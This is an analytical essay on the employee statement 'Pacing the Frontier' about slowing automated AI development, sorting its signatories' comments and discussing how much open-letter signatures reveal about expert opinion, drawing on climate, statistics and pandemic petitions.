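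Ball also said he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply said "we shouldn't do this ever", though Mowshowitz doubted this. Ball's comment surprised Kokotajlo, who had thought the drafters added the conditions as a concession to people like Ball. The conditions made the text acceptable to some people but may have made it worse for at least one reader.

Nine months later Ball, by then at OpenAI, signed the pacing statement, which calls for the kind of mechanisms he had found missing. He said he did not know whether or when slowing AI development would be necessary, but that failing to plan for it "would be negligent".

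### What the pacing statement asks for

The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* make one request, that the US government support international work on the technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI ...". They argue that society "may need the option to buy time", that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing everyone at once do not exist.

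Because of the words "may" and "option", someone can sign without believing that a slowdown is needed now, or ever. The verb "pace" is also vague, since it could mean a speed limit, a temporary halt, or just closer supervision of the speed. Lauren Deason, a machine learning engineer at Meta who signed, commented that "much more clarity will be needed" on what the key phrase means, and supported international cooperation to define it.

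The vagueness was at least partly deliberate. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Mowshowitz, who endorsed the statement, thought that using "pace" instead of "pause" was one of the best choices in it, and that many signatories would not have signed if it had said "stop". He also published, as thezvi, a clause-by-clause criticism by Nate Soares, who called "pace" a weasel word. Soares suspected that the public would take "address emerging risks" to refer to AI models breaking into other companies' computers, while signatories could mean machines replacing humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and thought this was the right decision.

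### Who signed and who commented

The launch-day copy of *Pacing the Frontier* has 867 named signatories, 267 anonymous signatories, and all 70 comments. Signatories and comments break down by employer as follows.

| Employer | Signatories | Comments | Share who commented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 22 | 4% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 15 | 5% |
| Google | 191 | 16 | 8% |
| Meta | 62 | 14 | 23% |
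| Others | 18 | 3 | 17% |
| Total | 1,134 | 70 | 6% |

Nearly half of the signatories worked at Anthropic. Most of the other 18 came from smaller laboratories such as Thinking Machines and Inherent, and a few came from larger companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Many gave no job title. Those who did include chief scientists and heads of safety teams, but also recruiters, account executives, a lawyer and a content producer, so the signatories are AI company employees in general, not just AI researchers.

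The counts below cover the 70 comments on the site on 28 July. The site soon showed 1,171 signatories and 76 comments, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories on 2 August.

### Sorting the comments

The comments can be sorted fairly well by whether the writer thinks AI development is already dangerously fast, whether they want a slowdown or only the option of one, and whether they fear that the remedy itself could do harm.

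| Question | Answer | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Is the present pace already dangerous? | Yes | 19 |
| | Not yet, or only if it accelerates | 13 |
| | No answer | 38 |
| Does the writer want a slowdown? | Yes | 9 |
| | Only the option or the tools | 19 |
| | No, more safety research instead | 1 |
| | No answer | 41 |
| Does the writer fear harm from the remedy? | Yes | 7 |
| | No fear mentioned | 63 |

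Twenty-four commenters, about a third, answered none of the three questions. Some wrote little more than a slogan, such as "Think of all we love", and others wrote about something else. Ullas Gargi of Meta praised the treaty that protected the ozone layer, and Francesca Surraco of Anthropic called for binding regulation without mentioning speed.

The sorting involves some judgement. On the question about pace, a "yes" means the writer called the present speed or the present race dangerous, or thought that safety work or society was already falling behind. Six of the 19 are borderline:

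- Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI, wrote only that society "might not be ready for" the current rate of progress.
- Matthew Rahtz of Google called the recent pace "a shock" and wanted better coordination to avoid catastrophe.
- Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thought that the dual uses of current AI "may justify pacing at this point".
- An anonymous Anthropic employee was terrified that society was not prepared.
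- David Clyde of OpenAI and Jeff Klingner of Google favoured a slowdown, which implies that they thought the current pace was too fast.

The comment from Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, is a borderline case of "not yet". He wrote that safety teams already have to sprint, but he expected that "at some point" they would face the problems that need more time.

Klingner, Clyde, Leo Gao of OpenAI and Luke Bennett of Anthropic clearly supported a slowdown. The other five were milder, saying for instance that the world should "take the time to do this right" or that "we should not rush into it". Max Kaufmann of Anthropic wrote that things were going too fast but proposed no remedy, so he counts as alarmed about the pace and as giving no answer on the slowdown. The same goes for Teddy Lee, who wrote "Seat belts and speed limits save lives", and for people who only repeated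 the statement's word "pacing".

Two of the 19 who wanted only the option are also borderline. One of them, Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic, wrote that "we need to build a way for us to all slow down", which could mean building it and using it immediately. Without the borderline cases, 4 people wanted a slowdown and 17 wanted only the option. Another reader would probably classify a few comments differently, but would have to read a lot into them to count more people for a slowdown than for the option.

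### From "deadly race" to "we may never need it"

Gao wrote the most alarmed comment on the list. He described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", in which AI becomes good enough at improving AI to set off a process like a nuclear chain reaction. He concluded that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Clyde, who works on the first and largest stage of training, was "quite afraid" of every path without "a near-future negotiated slowdown" and worried that the world would fail to negotiate one in time.

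Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, sounds about as worried. He thought new models were making the consequences of misuse and misalignment more serious every couple of weeks, and that the world might soon urgently want a slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". But he asked only for the option to slow or stop development at short notice.

Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wanted the same option for nearly the opposite reason. He did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet, but he thought automating AI research could make it so over the next couple of years. He called having the option "a no-brainer". Hadfield was the only commenter to say outright that the current pace was not dangerous, while the other 12 in his row said only that the danger lay in the future.

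Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called deliberate pacing "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" and added that "we may never need it". She signed because nobody can safely invent such a measure during a crisis. Danny Sawyer of Google was more skeptical, expecting pacing to be extremely difficult and possibly harmful. He signed because a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one if somebody does try it. Someone could sign for Sawyer's reason while hoping that no slowdown ever happens.

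Clyde and Song signed the same request, and neither misread it. But if governments built the tools and never used them, Clyde would presumably be dismayed, while Song might well be relieved.

None of the 13 people who placed the danger in the future asked for a slowdown, but nine of them asked for the option of one. The 19 who thought the present pace dangerous often made no demand. Four wanted a slowdown, three wanted the option, and 11 did not say. The remaining person, Grace Atwood of Anthropic, explained that to "slow down" should mean putting more of the industry's effort into safety, not doing less research and development.

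Some of the most informative comments describe the writers' own work. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the early training of Anthropic's models, wrote that AI was doing more of the coding and experiment design every month and that this had significantly sped up his team. Alex Cloud, also at Anthropic, said he had written his own code a year earlier and now only gave instructions. Outsiders can't easily observe this, so the comments are useful testimony about how far AI research had been automated. They are weaker evidence about the risk of catastrophe, and Joseph was not sure if or where the acceleration would level off.

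None of the 70 gave a probability of catastrophe. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were most likely but that the risk of catastrophic ones was high enough to take seriously. An anonymous Google employee preferred understanding to building "even if the risk is very low". Both views are close to the precautionary reading of the extinction statement, and just as hard to convert into a p(doom).

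### Fears about the remedy

Seven commenters worried that trying to pace AI might do harm. Three of them, Sawyer, Song and Achiam, feared clumsy or excessive rules. Song warned against arbitrary thresholds that miss the real risk and stifle innovation, and Achiam hoped that the tools would not be "expansive or excessive".

Another three worried about power. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines wrote that many proposals for a pause would concentrate control of AI, and he wanted people to start work early on a mechanism that avoids this. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI feared that rules covering only public models would push the most capable systems into private use, where few people could examine them. Joseph Krisciunas, also at OpenAI, gave what he called "a bit of a conflicted endorsement". He opposed regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to their own advantage, and was wary of what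 any government might do with such powerful technology. He signed anyway because he thought governments need to understand what is coming.

Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, supported the option to pace AI but wanted the United States to "maintain its edge in AI" and not slow down while others continued. His support for an actual slowdown would therefore depend on whether China and other countries joined. An anonymous colleague at OpenAI wanted an effort "not tied to any individual country or organization", although the petition was addressed to the US government.

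Four of these seven people worked at OpenAI and none at Anthropic, although Anthropic staff wrote more comments. The numbers are small enough that this difference may be due to chance, and one Anthropic commenter, Joe Carlsmith, only linked to his own long essay on restraining AI development.

### How the headlines put it

ABC13 Houston's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story, opens by saying that staff had urged the government to slow AI development, but its next paragraph gives the actual request, which was for tools. The headline of the AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) also overstates the request, which the article itself calls narrow. Washenko's headline, *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* (2026), uses a word that the statement avoids. Surraco would have been happy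 with that headline, but Krisciunas probably would not have been.

Most other headlines were more accurate. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) summarizes the text well. Bloomberg, NBC News and Politico used the verb "pace" in their headlines. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, mentioned help with "an AI slowdown plan" and explained that the statement did not ask any company to slow down now.

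The mistake is easy to make because pacing companies that are racing mostly means slowing them down, and a headline has no room for "the tools that might one day be needed to". The choice of quotations can also mislead. The Next Web said the letter was "not a call to stop", but ended with Gao's demand to slow the race and described it as the fix "the whole letter turns on". Only four of the 70 commenters clearly made that demand. Axios also quoted Gao, but said he "went further" than the petition. Both outlets probably chose his comment partly because it came first in the comment section of the statement's site. The organisers placed five other comments directly under the statement, and none of those asked for a slowdown.

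The superintelligence statement had been described in a similar way. Russell had rejected both "ban" and "moratorium" as descriptions of it. Bloomberg used "ban" in its headline, though its first sentence gave the condition about safety, and the Center for AI Safety used "moratorium" in the heading of its newsletter item.

### The 94% who did not comment

Only about 6% of the signatories left a comment, and they were probably not typical, because people with strong fears or reservations have more reason to write one than people who simply agree. Meta employees made up about 5% of the signatories but wrote 20% of the comments. Named signatories commented at a rate of 7.5%, against 1.9% for anonymous ones, so the comments are very little evidence of what the people who felt least able to speak openly believe. The other 1,064 signatories could lean either way, so the proportions in the table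 should not be applied to them.

A few signatories explained themselves elsewhere. Robert O'Callahan, a software engineer at Google, expressed no reservations in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), writing that he signed "for a very simple reason: I agree with the statement". He believed that everyone he knew who had signed was sincere, and that critics looked for hidden motives partly because it would be disturbing if people really thought things were this serious.

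Other signatories differed as much as the commenters did over the pace of AI development. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wrote that a change of pace "may be needed" and that having the option was obviously good. Vie McCoy of OpenAI was "not in favor of stopping" and promised to fight any pause that risked becoming permanent. Geoff Penington of OpenAI used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, but now "kind of" wished they were harder to find. According to The AI Daily Brief's summary, the OpenAI researcher known as roon would have pressed a magic button for a global slowdown that day.

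Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was second on the list and left no comment. In an essay published by 9 September, he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). This claim is much stronger than anything in the statement. He may already have believed it when he signed in July, or come to believe it over the summer.

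## How much does a signature tell us about one expert, or about a whole field?

Most people who sign a letter never explain why, so we have only the signature to judge their views by. Experts who are worried about AI are presumably more likely to sign a letter about its dangers than experts who aren't, so a signature is some evidence that the signer is worried. The strength of that evidence depends on how often unworried experts sign too.

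### What goes into the decision to sign

At least five things affect whether somebody signs: whether they agree with the text, whether they expect the letter to achieve anything, social pressure, the possible cost to their career, and whether anybody asked them. A crude model is that people sign if the letter reaches them in time and

agreement + expected effect + social pressure − career cost > 0

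Two hypothetical researchers might score as follows. The first is very worried about AI (4), but she thinks letters achieve nothing (0), feels no pressure to sign (0) and has an employer who would be furious if she did (5). Her total is −1, so she doesn't sign. The second is only slightly worried (1), but he expects the letter to get some attention (1), his head of department is collecting signatures (2) and he risks nothing by signing (0). His total is 4, so he signs. Anyone who judged their worry by the list of names would wrongly conclude that he is more worried than she is.

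Some of the best data on these motives come from surveys of people who signed a letter about statistics. In March 2019 the journal *Nature* published a comment urging scientists to stop calling results "statistically significant", a label they usually apply when a number called the p-value falls below 0.05. The comment had three authors and 854 signatories, and two teams surveyed the signatories within two months. *Petitions in scientific argumentation* (Hardwicke and Ioannidis, 2019) is based on 248 replies (29%), and *How feasible is it to abandon statistical significance?* (Diaz-Quijano, Calixto and da Silva, 2020) is based on 151 valid replies (18%).

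Nearly everyone who replied agreed with the main idea of retiring statistical significance. Diaz-Quijano and colleagues found that 65% agreed strongly and another 32% agreed partly. But only 15% of the respondents to Hardwicke and Ioannidis's survey agreed with every word, and 17% had signed after reading only a summary of the draft.

In the same survey, 83% said they had signed to draw attention to the argument, and 31% thought the signatures would make it more convincing. Hardwicke and Ioannidis consider the second motive a fallacy, because an argument doesn't get better when more people support it. That seems a bit strict, since if each signatory had checked the argument, their agreement would be some evidence that it is sound.

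Social pressure is harder to measure. Only 9 of the 151 people in the other survey said the prestige of the authors had influenced them, and 12 mentioned the prestige of the journal. But people may not notice this influence, or may not want to admit it. Ioannidis (2020), in *Scientific petitions and open letters in the covid-19 era*, argues that junior researchers face "covert coercion" when their seniors encourage them to sign a letter, even if the invitation sounds relaxed.

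The letter's three authors recruited signatories by email, on Twitter and through *Abandon / Retire Statistical Significance* (2019), a post on a popular statistics blog. Regular readers of that blog were much more likely to hear about the letter than, say, a chemist who had never thought about p-values.

Of the signatories who answered Diaz-Quijano and colleagues, about 42% were neutral about using the term "statistical significance" in future papers or would probably use it again, despite having signed the letter. This may be because journals and reviewers expect the term. Diaz-Quijano and colleagues themselves disagreed with the letter's recommendation and preferred to teach people to use the concept properly.

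So a signature on this letter was a good guide to someone's general attitude, but not to the details of their opinion or what they would do next. Neither team surveyed people who had not signed, so neither could say what share of scientists agreed with the letter.

### What one signature is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how strong a piece of evidence is. For a signature, it is the probability that a worried expert signs, divided by the probability that an unworried expert signs. If both are equally likely to sign, the ratio is 1 and the signature is not evidence of whether the expert is worried.

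Suppose that 40% of the experts in a field are worried about AI, and that 30% of the worried ones sign a letter, compared with 10% of the rest. The likelihood ratio is 30% / 10% = 3. In a field of 1,000 experts:

- 400 are worried, and 120 of them sign.
- 600 are not worried, and 60 of them sign.

This makes 180 signatories, of whom 120, or 67%, are worried. Learning that somebody signed therefore raises the probability that they are worried from 40% to 67%. Using odds can be quicker. The odds of worry start at 40:60, and multiplying them by 3 gives 120:60, which is again 67%.

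A missing signature is much weaker evidence. Of the 820 people who did not sign, 280 (34%) are worried. Not signing lowers the probability that someone is worried by only six percentage points, because most worried people didn't sign either.

The likelihood ratio may also depend more on whom the organisers contact than on who agrees to sign. Suppose that they contact 60% of the worried experts but only 20% of the others, and that half of those contacted in each group sign. The signing rates are again 30% and 10%, so a signature still raises the probability that an expert is worried to 67%. But all of that information comes from the organisers' choice of whom to contact. If we already knew that they had contacted an expert, the probability would be 67% whether or not the expert signed.

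When someone signs several letters, multiplying the ratios is right only if the decisions to sign are independent once we know what the person believes. In that case, two signatures with a ratio of 3 each would raise the probability from 40% to 86%. But the decisions usually aren't independent, because some people like signing letters and organisers go back to those who signed last time. Yoshua Bengio has signed at least five of the seven texts in this series, and the fifth signature can't have added much evidence about his views.

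A letter that is dangerous to sign may get far fewer signatures, but each one can be stronger evidence that the signer is worried. If signing could get people fired, perhaps 5% of worried experts would sign and 0.5% of the rest. Each signature would then have a likelihood ratio of 10 and raise the probability that the signer is worried from 40% to 87%. If the boss has signed and invites everyone to join in, the rates might be 20% and 8%, and a signature would raise the probability to only 63%. The example assumes that danger deters unworried experts more than worried ones, which seems plausible but may not always be true.

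### Why a count does not give a proportion

Journalists usually report the total, and it is natural to read a large total as a sign that much of the field agrees. Call the number of experts N, the share who are worried w, the signing rate among the worried a, and the signing rate among the rest b. The number of signatures S is then

S = N[wa + (1 − w)b]

Newspapers report S. Somebody might be able to estimate N. But this still leaves three unknowns in one equation, so very different fields can produce the same list. Here are three ways to get 180 signatures from 1,000 experts:

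| Worried share of the field (w) | Worried who sign (a) | Others who sign (b) | Signatures | Signatories who are worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 0% | 180 | 100% |
| 40% | 30% | 10% | 180 | 67% |
| 80% | 20% | 10% | 180 | 89% |

In the first row, only a small minority of experts are worried, and nearly all of them sign, while nobody else does. In the last row, four fifths of the field are worried, but most of them don't sign. Interviewing the signatories would not help much to tell these two cases apart, since nearly all of them would be worried in both.

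Solving the equation for w gives

w = (S/N − b) / (a − b)

When the signing rates are close together, the estimated worried share is very sensitive to them. In the last row of the table, raising b from 10% to 15% lowers that share from 80% to 60%. At 18% it falls to zero, because the unworried alone would account for all the signatures.

The number of experts in the field, N, is also hard to pin down. The field could mean everyone who has published at a big machine learning conference, everyone who works on the most advanced models, or everyone with a relevant degree. These groups differ in size by orders of magnitude, and a letter that anyone can sign online isn't tied to any one of them.

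### What would pin the proportion down

The most useful thing the organisers could publish is the list of people they invited, or at least its length, along with how many refused and why. Suppose they invited 600 experts and 180 signed, all of them worried. Of the other 420, 120 said they shared the worry but didn't want to sign, 100 said they weren't worried, and 200 never answered. Between 300 and 500 of the 600 experts would then be worried (50% to 83%), depending on the views of those who never answered.

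This range is wide, but a count of signatures alone doesn't give any range. The range would also apply only to the people invited. To say something about the whole field, the organisers would have to invite a random sample of it. That would be a survey, with the usual problem that some people don't reply.

We can also estimate *a* by finding a group whose beliefs we already know from another source and counting how many of them signed. Data from climate science let us do this.

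### Signing shares at the AI companies

The pacing statement, open only to employees of AI companies, comes closer than most letters to having a known N, but the headcounts are still patchy. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) put OpenAI's workforce at an estimated fewer than 10,000 people in February, and that of Alphabet, Google's parent company, at nearly 200,000 the year before. Combining these with the launch-day list in *Pacing the Frontier* gives:

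| Company | Signatories | Headcount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 330 | Under 10,000 | Over 3.3% |
| Alphabet | 191 | Nearly 200,000 | About 0.1% |

OpenAI's share could be lower if the company grew a lot between February and July. The only figure for Anthropic is Andrew Trask's rough LinkedIn estimate of 9.8%.

Trask's figure for Google DeepMind was 1.9%, about 20 times the share for Alphabet. Neither figure is wrong, but Alphabet is too broad a denominator, because most of its employees work on things like search, advertising and phones, and many have probably never seen the statement. DeepMind is slightly too narrow, because the list gives most of these signatories' employer simply as Google, and they include people from other parts of the company, such as a security officer at Google Cloud. Someone could make support at Google look large or tiny by choosing a different denominator.

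Even with an exact headcount, the share of staff who signed would not be the share who agree. Suppose 3.3% of OpenAI's staff signed, and nobody signed without agreeing, so b is zero. If half of those who agreed signed, then 6.6% of staff agreed. If one in twenty of them signed, then 66% agreed.

Differences between companies are hard to interpret for the same reason. Anthropic's share was about three times OpenAI's, which might mean that its staff were more worried. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did several other co-founders, so employees who signed were agreeing with their leaders. At OpenAI, the chief scientist and the chief research officer signed. The company also said, in a statement Mowshowitz quotes, that "at some point in the future" AI might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Signing was probably quite safe at both companies, and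 on some teams it was perhaps even a little awkward not to sign.

By the evening of 26 February, more than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed the earlier letter against military uses of AI, according to Axios. The pacing statement later got eight times as many signatures from OpenAI, but only about 20% more from Google. This may be because OpenAI endorsed the pacing statement, while the February letter pressed employers to take a stand they had not taken. But the February letter's total more than doubled after Axios's count, so the real gap must be smaller.

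### Climate researchers and their petitions

Climate scientists had this argument long before AI researchers did. In *Expert Credibility in Climate Change*, Anderegg, Prall and colleagues (2010) sorted 1,372 researchers into two groups by the documents they had put their names to. The "convinced" had either signed one of four statements calling for action or contributed to the physical science volume of a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. The "unconvinced" had signed statements doubting human-caused warming.

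Anderegg and colleagues then compared how much the two groups had published on the climate. They included only researchers with at least 20 publications, which removed about 80% of the unconvinced and left 93 of them. According to Scientific American, the unconvinced made up 2.5% of the 200 most prolific researchers. The widely quoted conclusion was that about 97% of the leading researchers in the study accepted that humans were causing most of the recent warming.

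Gavin Schmidt and Eric Steig, two climate scientists who discussed the paper on the blog RealClimate, thought it reasonable to check the credentials of people who sign public statements. But they noted that signatories don't necessarily believe everything in a statement they sign. One sceptical statement implied that nobody could attribute warming to humans unless it exceeded all known natural variation, which would require the planet to be hotter than it was in the age of the dinosaurs. They doubted that Richard Lindzen, a prominent sceptic who had signed it, believed this. They thought such letters were probably valid indicators of political preferences, but less clearly of scientific opinion. Steig also thought some of the classifications in the underlying database were inappropriate.

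Others objected that the study left out everyone who had neither signed a public statement nor worked on the IPCC report. Anderegg and colleagues accepted this. They noted that some employers forbid staff to sign such statements and that some scientists refuse on principle, and added that "the undeclared are not necessarily undecided". They also pointed to a survey of 3,146 earth scientists, in which 97% of the actively publishing climate researchers said human activity was a significant factor in changing temperatures.

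The survey is the reason to trust the 97% figure. In the signature study, researchers could count as convinced by writing part of a report, but could count as unconvinced only by signing something. Still, the study offers some good evidence that people didn't sign carelessly. If they had, many should have ended up in both groups, but only three of the 1,372 did, and two of those had added their names to a statement by mistake.

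The reply to critics also contains the numbers needed to estimate a. Of the 619 contributors to the IPCC volume, 117 had signed one of the statements calling for action and one had signed a sceptical statement. Anderegg and colleagues assume that nearly all the contributors accepted the report's main conclusion, which seems fair, since they helped write it. If so, only about 19% of a group of convinced experts had signed any of the four statements. Someone who counted only signers as convinced would have concluded that about four fifths of the contributors were unconvinced.

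Part of the reason is that the statements called for policies as well as describing the science. But AI letters often do the same, and there is no obvious reason worried AI researchers would be keener to sign than convinced climate scientists are. The 117 to 1 split among the contributors, however, is very informative, because it compares people from the same group who had chances to sign on either side.

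The Oregon Petition shows how a large number of signatures can mislead. Arthur Robinson, a chemist, started it in 1998 to oppose the Kyoto Protocol, and more than 31,000 Americans eventually signed it. They declared that there was no convincing evidence that greenhouse gases would cause catastrophic warming. Most of them had never studied the climate, because anyone with a bachelor's degree in a scientific or technical subject could sign. Millions of people were therefore eligible, and if there were 10 million, about 0.3% of them signed.

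In 2001 Scientific American picked 30 names at random from the 1,400 or so signatories of the petition who claimed a doctorate in a climate-related science, and managed to identify 26 of them. Eleven said they still agreed with the petition, six said they would not sign it now, and three did not remember it. The other six had died or did not answer. The sample was small, but the method takes little work, and anyone could use it on a letter about AI.

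Some lists of signatories include people who deny having signed. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, a study of misleading arguments about climate change, describes the 1995 Leipzig Declaration, which claimed to refute the scientific consensus. The declaration had 105 signatories, many from unrelated fields, and 12 denied having signed it.

### The two pandemic declarations

In October 2020, two groups of scientists published opposing letters about COVID-19. The Great Barrington Declaration proposed protecting the people most at risk while everyone else returned to near-normal life. The John Snow Memorandum replied that this would not work, and that letting the virus spread among the young would endanger everyone. Supporters of the memorandum often called the declaration a fringe view.

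Ioannidis (2022), in *Citation impact and social media visibility of Great Barrington and John Snow*, tested this by looking up how often other scientists had cited the original signatories. A scientist counted as top-cited if they ranked in roughly the top 2% of their field, over their career or in 2019 alone.

| | Great Barrington | John Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Original signatories | 47 | 34 |
| Top-cited | 21 (45%) | 15 (44%) |
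| Top-cited in a random 30 from the longer list | 5 | 3 |
| Original signatories with a Twitter account, April 2021 | 19 | 34 |

The differences in citations were well within what chance could produce, but the difference in Twitter followings was enormous. Ioannidis concluded that the declaration was "clearly not a fringe minority report", and suggested that its opponents' following on social media had made their position look dominant. He also wrote that the declaration's view might be the more common one among the most cited scientists.

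The first conclusion has some support, at least if "fringe" means that nobody with a distinguished record signed. The suggestion about the most cited scientists has hardly any. It depends on what share of top-cited scientists agreed with each letter, but the table shows what share of the signatories were top-cited. The database behind the study covers about 8 million authors, so the top 2% should be around 160,000 people. Thirty-six of them were original signatories of one letter or the other. The signatures don't show what the rest believed, and the 36 were on the lists partly because the drafters knew them.

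The longer lists of signatories don't help much. By April 2021 the declaration had a claimed 13,796 signatures from medical and public health scientists, but its website gave details for only 443 of them, so Ioannidis had to draw his sample from those. He acknowledged that the named signatories were probably more prominent than the rest, and that citations miss a lot of what makes a good scientist.

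David Gorski, a surgeon and a fierce critic of the declaration, attacked another part of the paper, in which Ioannidis calculated each popular signatory's "Kardashian index". The index compares Twitter followers with citations and is supposed to reveal scientists who are more famous than their work deserves. Neil Hall, who invented it in 2014 using a "randomish selection" of 40 scientists, has said he meant it as satire. Gorski also pointed out that young scientists easily get a high score because they haven't had time to collect citations.

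Ioannidis himself had made the more basic objection sixteen months earlier, in a 2020 essay on petitions. He called vote counting "a faulty method of scientific inference" and wrote that signatories' credentials do little to validate what they sign. The 2022 paper is partly consistent with this, because he was answering people who had already used credentials against the declaration. But his remark about which view was more common among the most cited scientists seems to be the sort of inference he had warned against.

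### Letters on the other side

AI has had counter-letters too. In July 2023 BCS, the professional body for computing in Britain, published one to "counter 'A.I. doom'". *A.I. experts downplay 'nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords'* (Taylor, 2023) reports that it had more than 1,370 signatories, mostly from the UK, including company founders, chief executives and academics. The letter's central claim was that AI is "not an existential threat to humanity" and would be a force for good if we made the right decisions about it.

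The extinction statement had launched seven weeks earlier with about 350 names, so a simple count would put the optimists ahead by almost four to one. The pause letter had over 31,000, which would put the optimists behind by more than twenty to one. Neither comparison means much. BCS wrote and circulated the optimists' letter and could recruit from its large membership of IT professionals, while the Center for AI Safety sought prominent scientists and executives. The letters also had different signing rates, and nobody knows what those rates were.

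The BCS letter is ambiguous too. Taylor reports that it called for professional standards, international collaboration and strong regulation. A signatory might have cared mainly about licensing AI developers and skimmed the sentence about existential threats, much as Schneier had skimmed the word "extinction". Someone with a p(doom) of 1% might also have thought "not an existential threat" was close enough to their view.

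The open-weights letter of July 2026 tells us less about what experts believe, because companies signed it. Microsoft organised the letter, which defends AI models that anyone can download and run, and its 235 signatories include NVIDIA, Amazon and the Linux Foundation (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The letter argues that relying only on closed models would concentrate power in a few hands and make failures harder for outsiders to detect.

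A company's signature is a decision by its management, and may reflect its business more than its engineers' beliefs. NVIDIA, for example, sells the chips that people use to run these models. Ioannidis complained in 2020 that petitions hardly ever disclose conflicts of interest, which a scientific journal would require. The same complaint applies to the pacing statement, since many employees of AI companies own shares in them, although their financial interest seems to favour going faster.

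The open-weights letter is also compatible with the pacing statement, and OpenAI signed the first and endorsed the second. One can want people to be free to download models and also want governments to be able to slow down automated AI research, even if the two policies might interfere with each other. Here too, a missing signature did not mean support for the opposite policy. Anthropic did not sign the open-weights letter, but Willison quotes its response that it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

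### What a signature can prove

Signatures are much better at refuting sweeping claims than at measuring opinion. For example, one counterexample refutes the claim that no serious expert thinks AI could cause human extinction, however many people were invited to sign and whatever share of them did. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who clearly understand neural networks, both signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

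A signature is good evidence of what an expert believes only if it is genuine, the signatory knows the subject, and the text contains the claim. Each condition has failed at some point. Twelve people denied signing the Leipzig Declaration, most signatories of the Oregon Petition were not climate scientists, and Schneier signed a sentence about extinction without believing in the risk. It is therefore safer to rely on signatories who have also explained their views elsewhere, as Hinton and Bengio have done many times.

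A named signature also shows that the person is willing to be publicly associated with the claim. Colleagues can ask them to defend it, and they may look foolish if it turns out to be wrong. Their willingness is worth knowing about in a field where people used to keep quiet about a worry because it sounded like science fiction. An anonymous signature may well be sincere, but it can't show that willingness.

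The same reasoning works against the worried side. The academics who signed the BCS letter are evidence against the claim that all computer scientists expect a catastrophe. Ten well-informed signatories are enough to refute the claim that "no serious expert thinks so", and another thousand names would not make the refutation any stronger.

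## Do open letters build coalitions?

Another thousand signatures may add little evidence about what experts believe, but they can still change what people do. A researcher who is worried about AI and assumes that her colleagues aren't will probably keep quiet for fear of looking foolish or damaging her career. If hundreds of those colleagues then sign a public letter, she learns that she was wrong about them and may be willing to sign the next one.

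### Why worried people stay silent

Suppose ten researchers in a laboratory all think AI development is going too fast, and each would say so if the others did. Nobody has complained, so each concludes that the other nine aren't worried. They all keep quiet, which seems to confirm the mistake.

Telling the researchers the truth privately might not help. If someone emails each of them separately to say that all ten are worried, each learns this but may think she is the only one who got the email, and so still expect the others to say nothing. The researchers need common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. An announcement at a staff meeting would create it, because all ten would hear the news and see the others hearing it.

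In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe used this idea to explain public ceremonies. He argues that people often want to take part in something only if others do, so they need to know what others know. Virginia Postrel illustrates his argument with a presidential inauguration. Viewers learn who the president is, but they also learn that everybody else is watching, and this helps make the president's authority legitimate.

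A published list of signatories can make a shared worry common knowledge. A survey result can do this too, once newspapers report it, but an anonymous survey gives only a percentage. A list also shows a researcher which colleagues she could talk to.

An open letter, though, makes it common knowledge only that these people signed this text. After Bruce Schneier signed the extinction statement, many readers shared a false belief about him.

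### How one signature can bring in seven more

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) analyzes what happens when people wait for each other to act. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act first. It depends on what the person stands to gain or lose, so two people can have the same threshold for different reasons.

In Granovetter's example, 100 people are standing in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, nobody joins the first rioter. The two crowds are almost identical, which is why Granovetter thought it "hazardous to infer individual dispositions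 from aggregate outcomes".

An open letter can work the same way. Suppose ten equally worried researchers will sign once they see 0, 1, 2, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 names respectively. The organisers update the list once a day. The last column shows what happens if they also recruit a retired professor who has nothing to lose and signs at once.

| Day | Signatures without the professor | Signatures with the professor |
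|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 3 | 10 |
| 6 | 3 | 11 |

Without the professor, the letter stops at three names, because the next two people will sign only after a fourth name appears. With the professor, everybody signs. The ten researchers are equally worried in both cases, but a journalist would see a failed letter in one and a unanimous department in the other. The count of signatures depends on the signing rate among worried researchers, and one person has raised that rate from 30% to 100%.

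In general, if r(t) is the share of people who have joined by time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower, then

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

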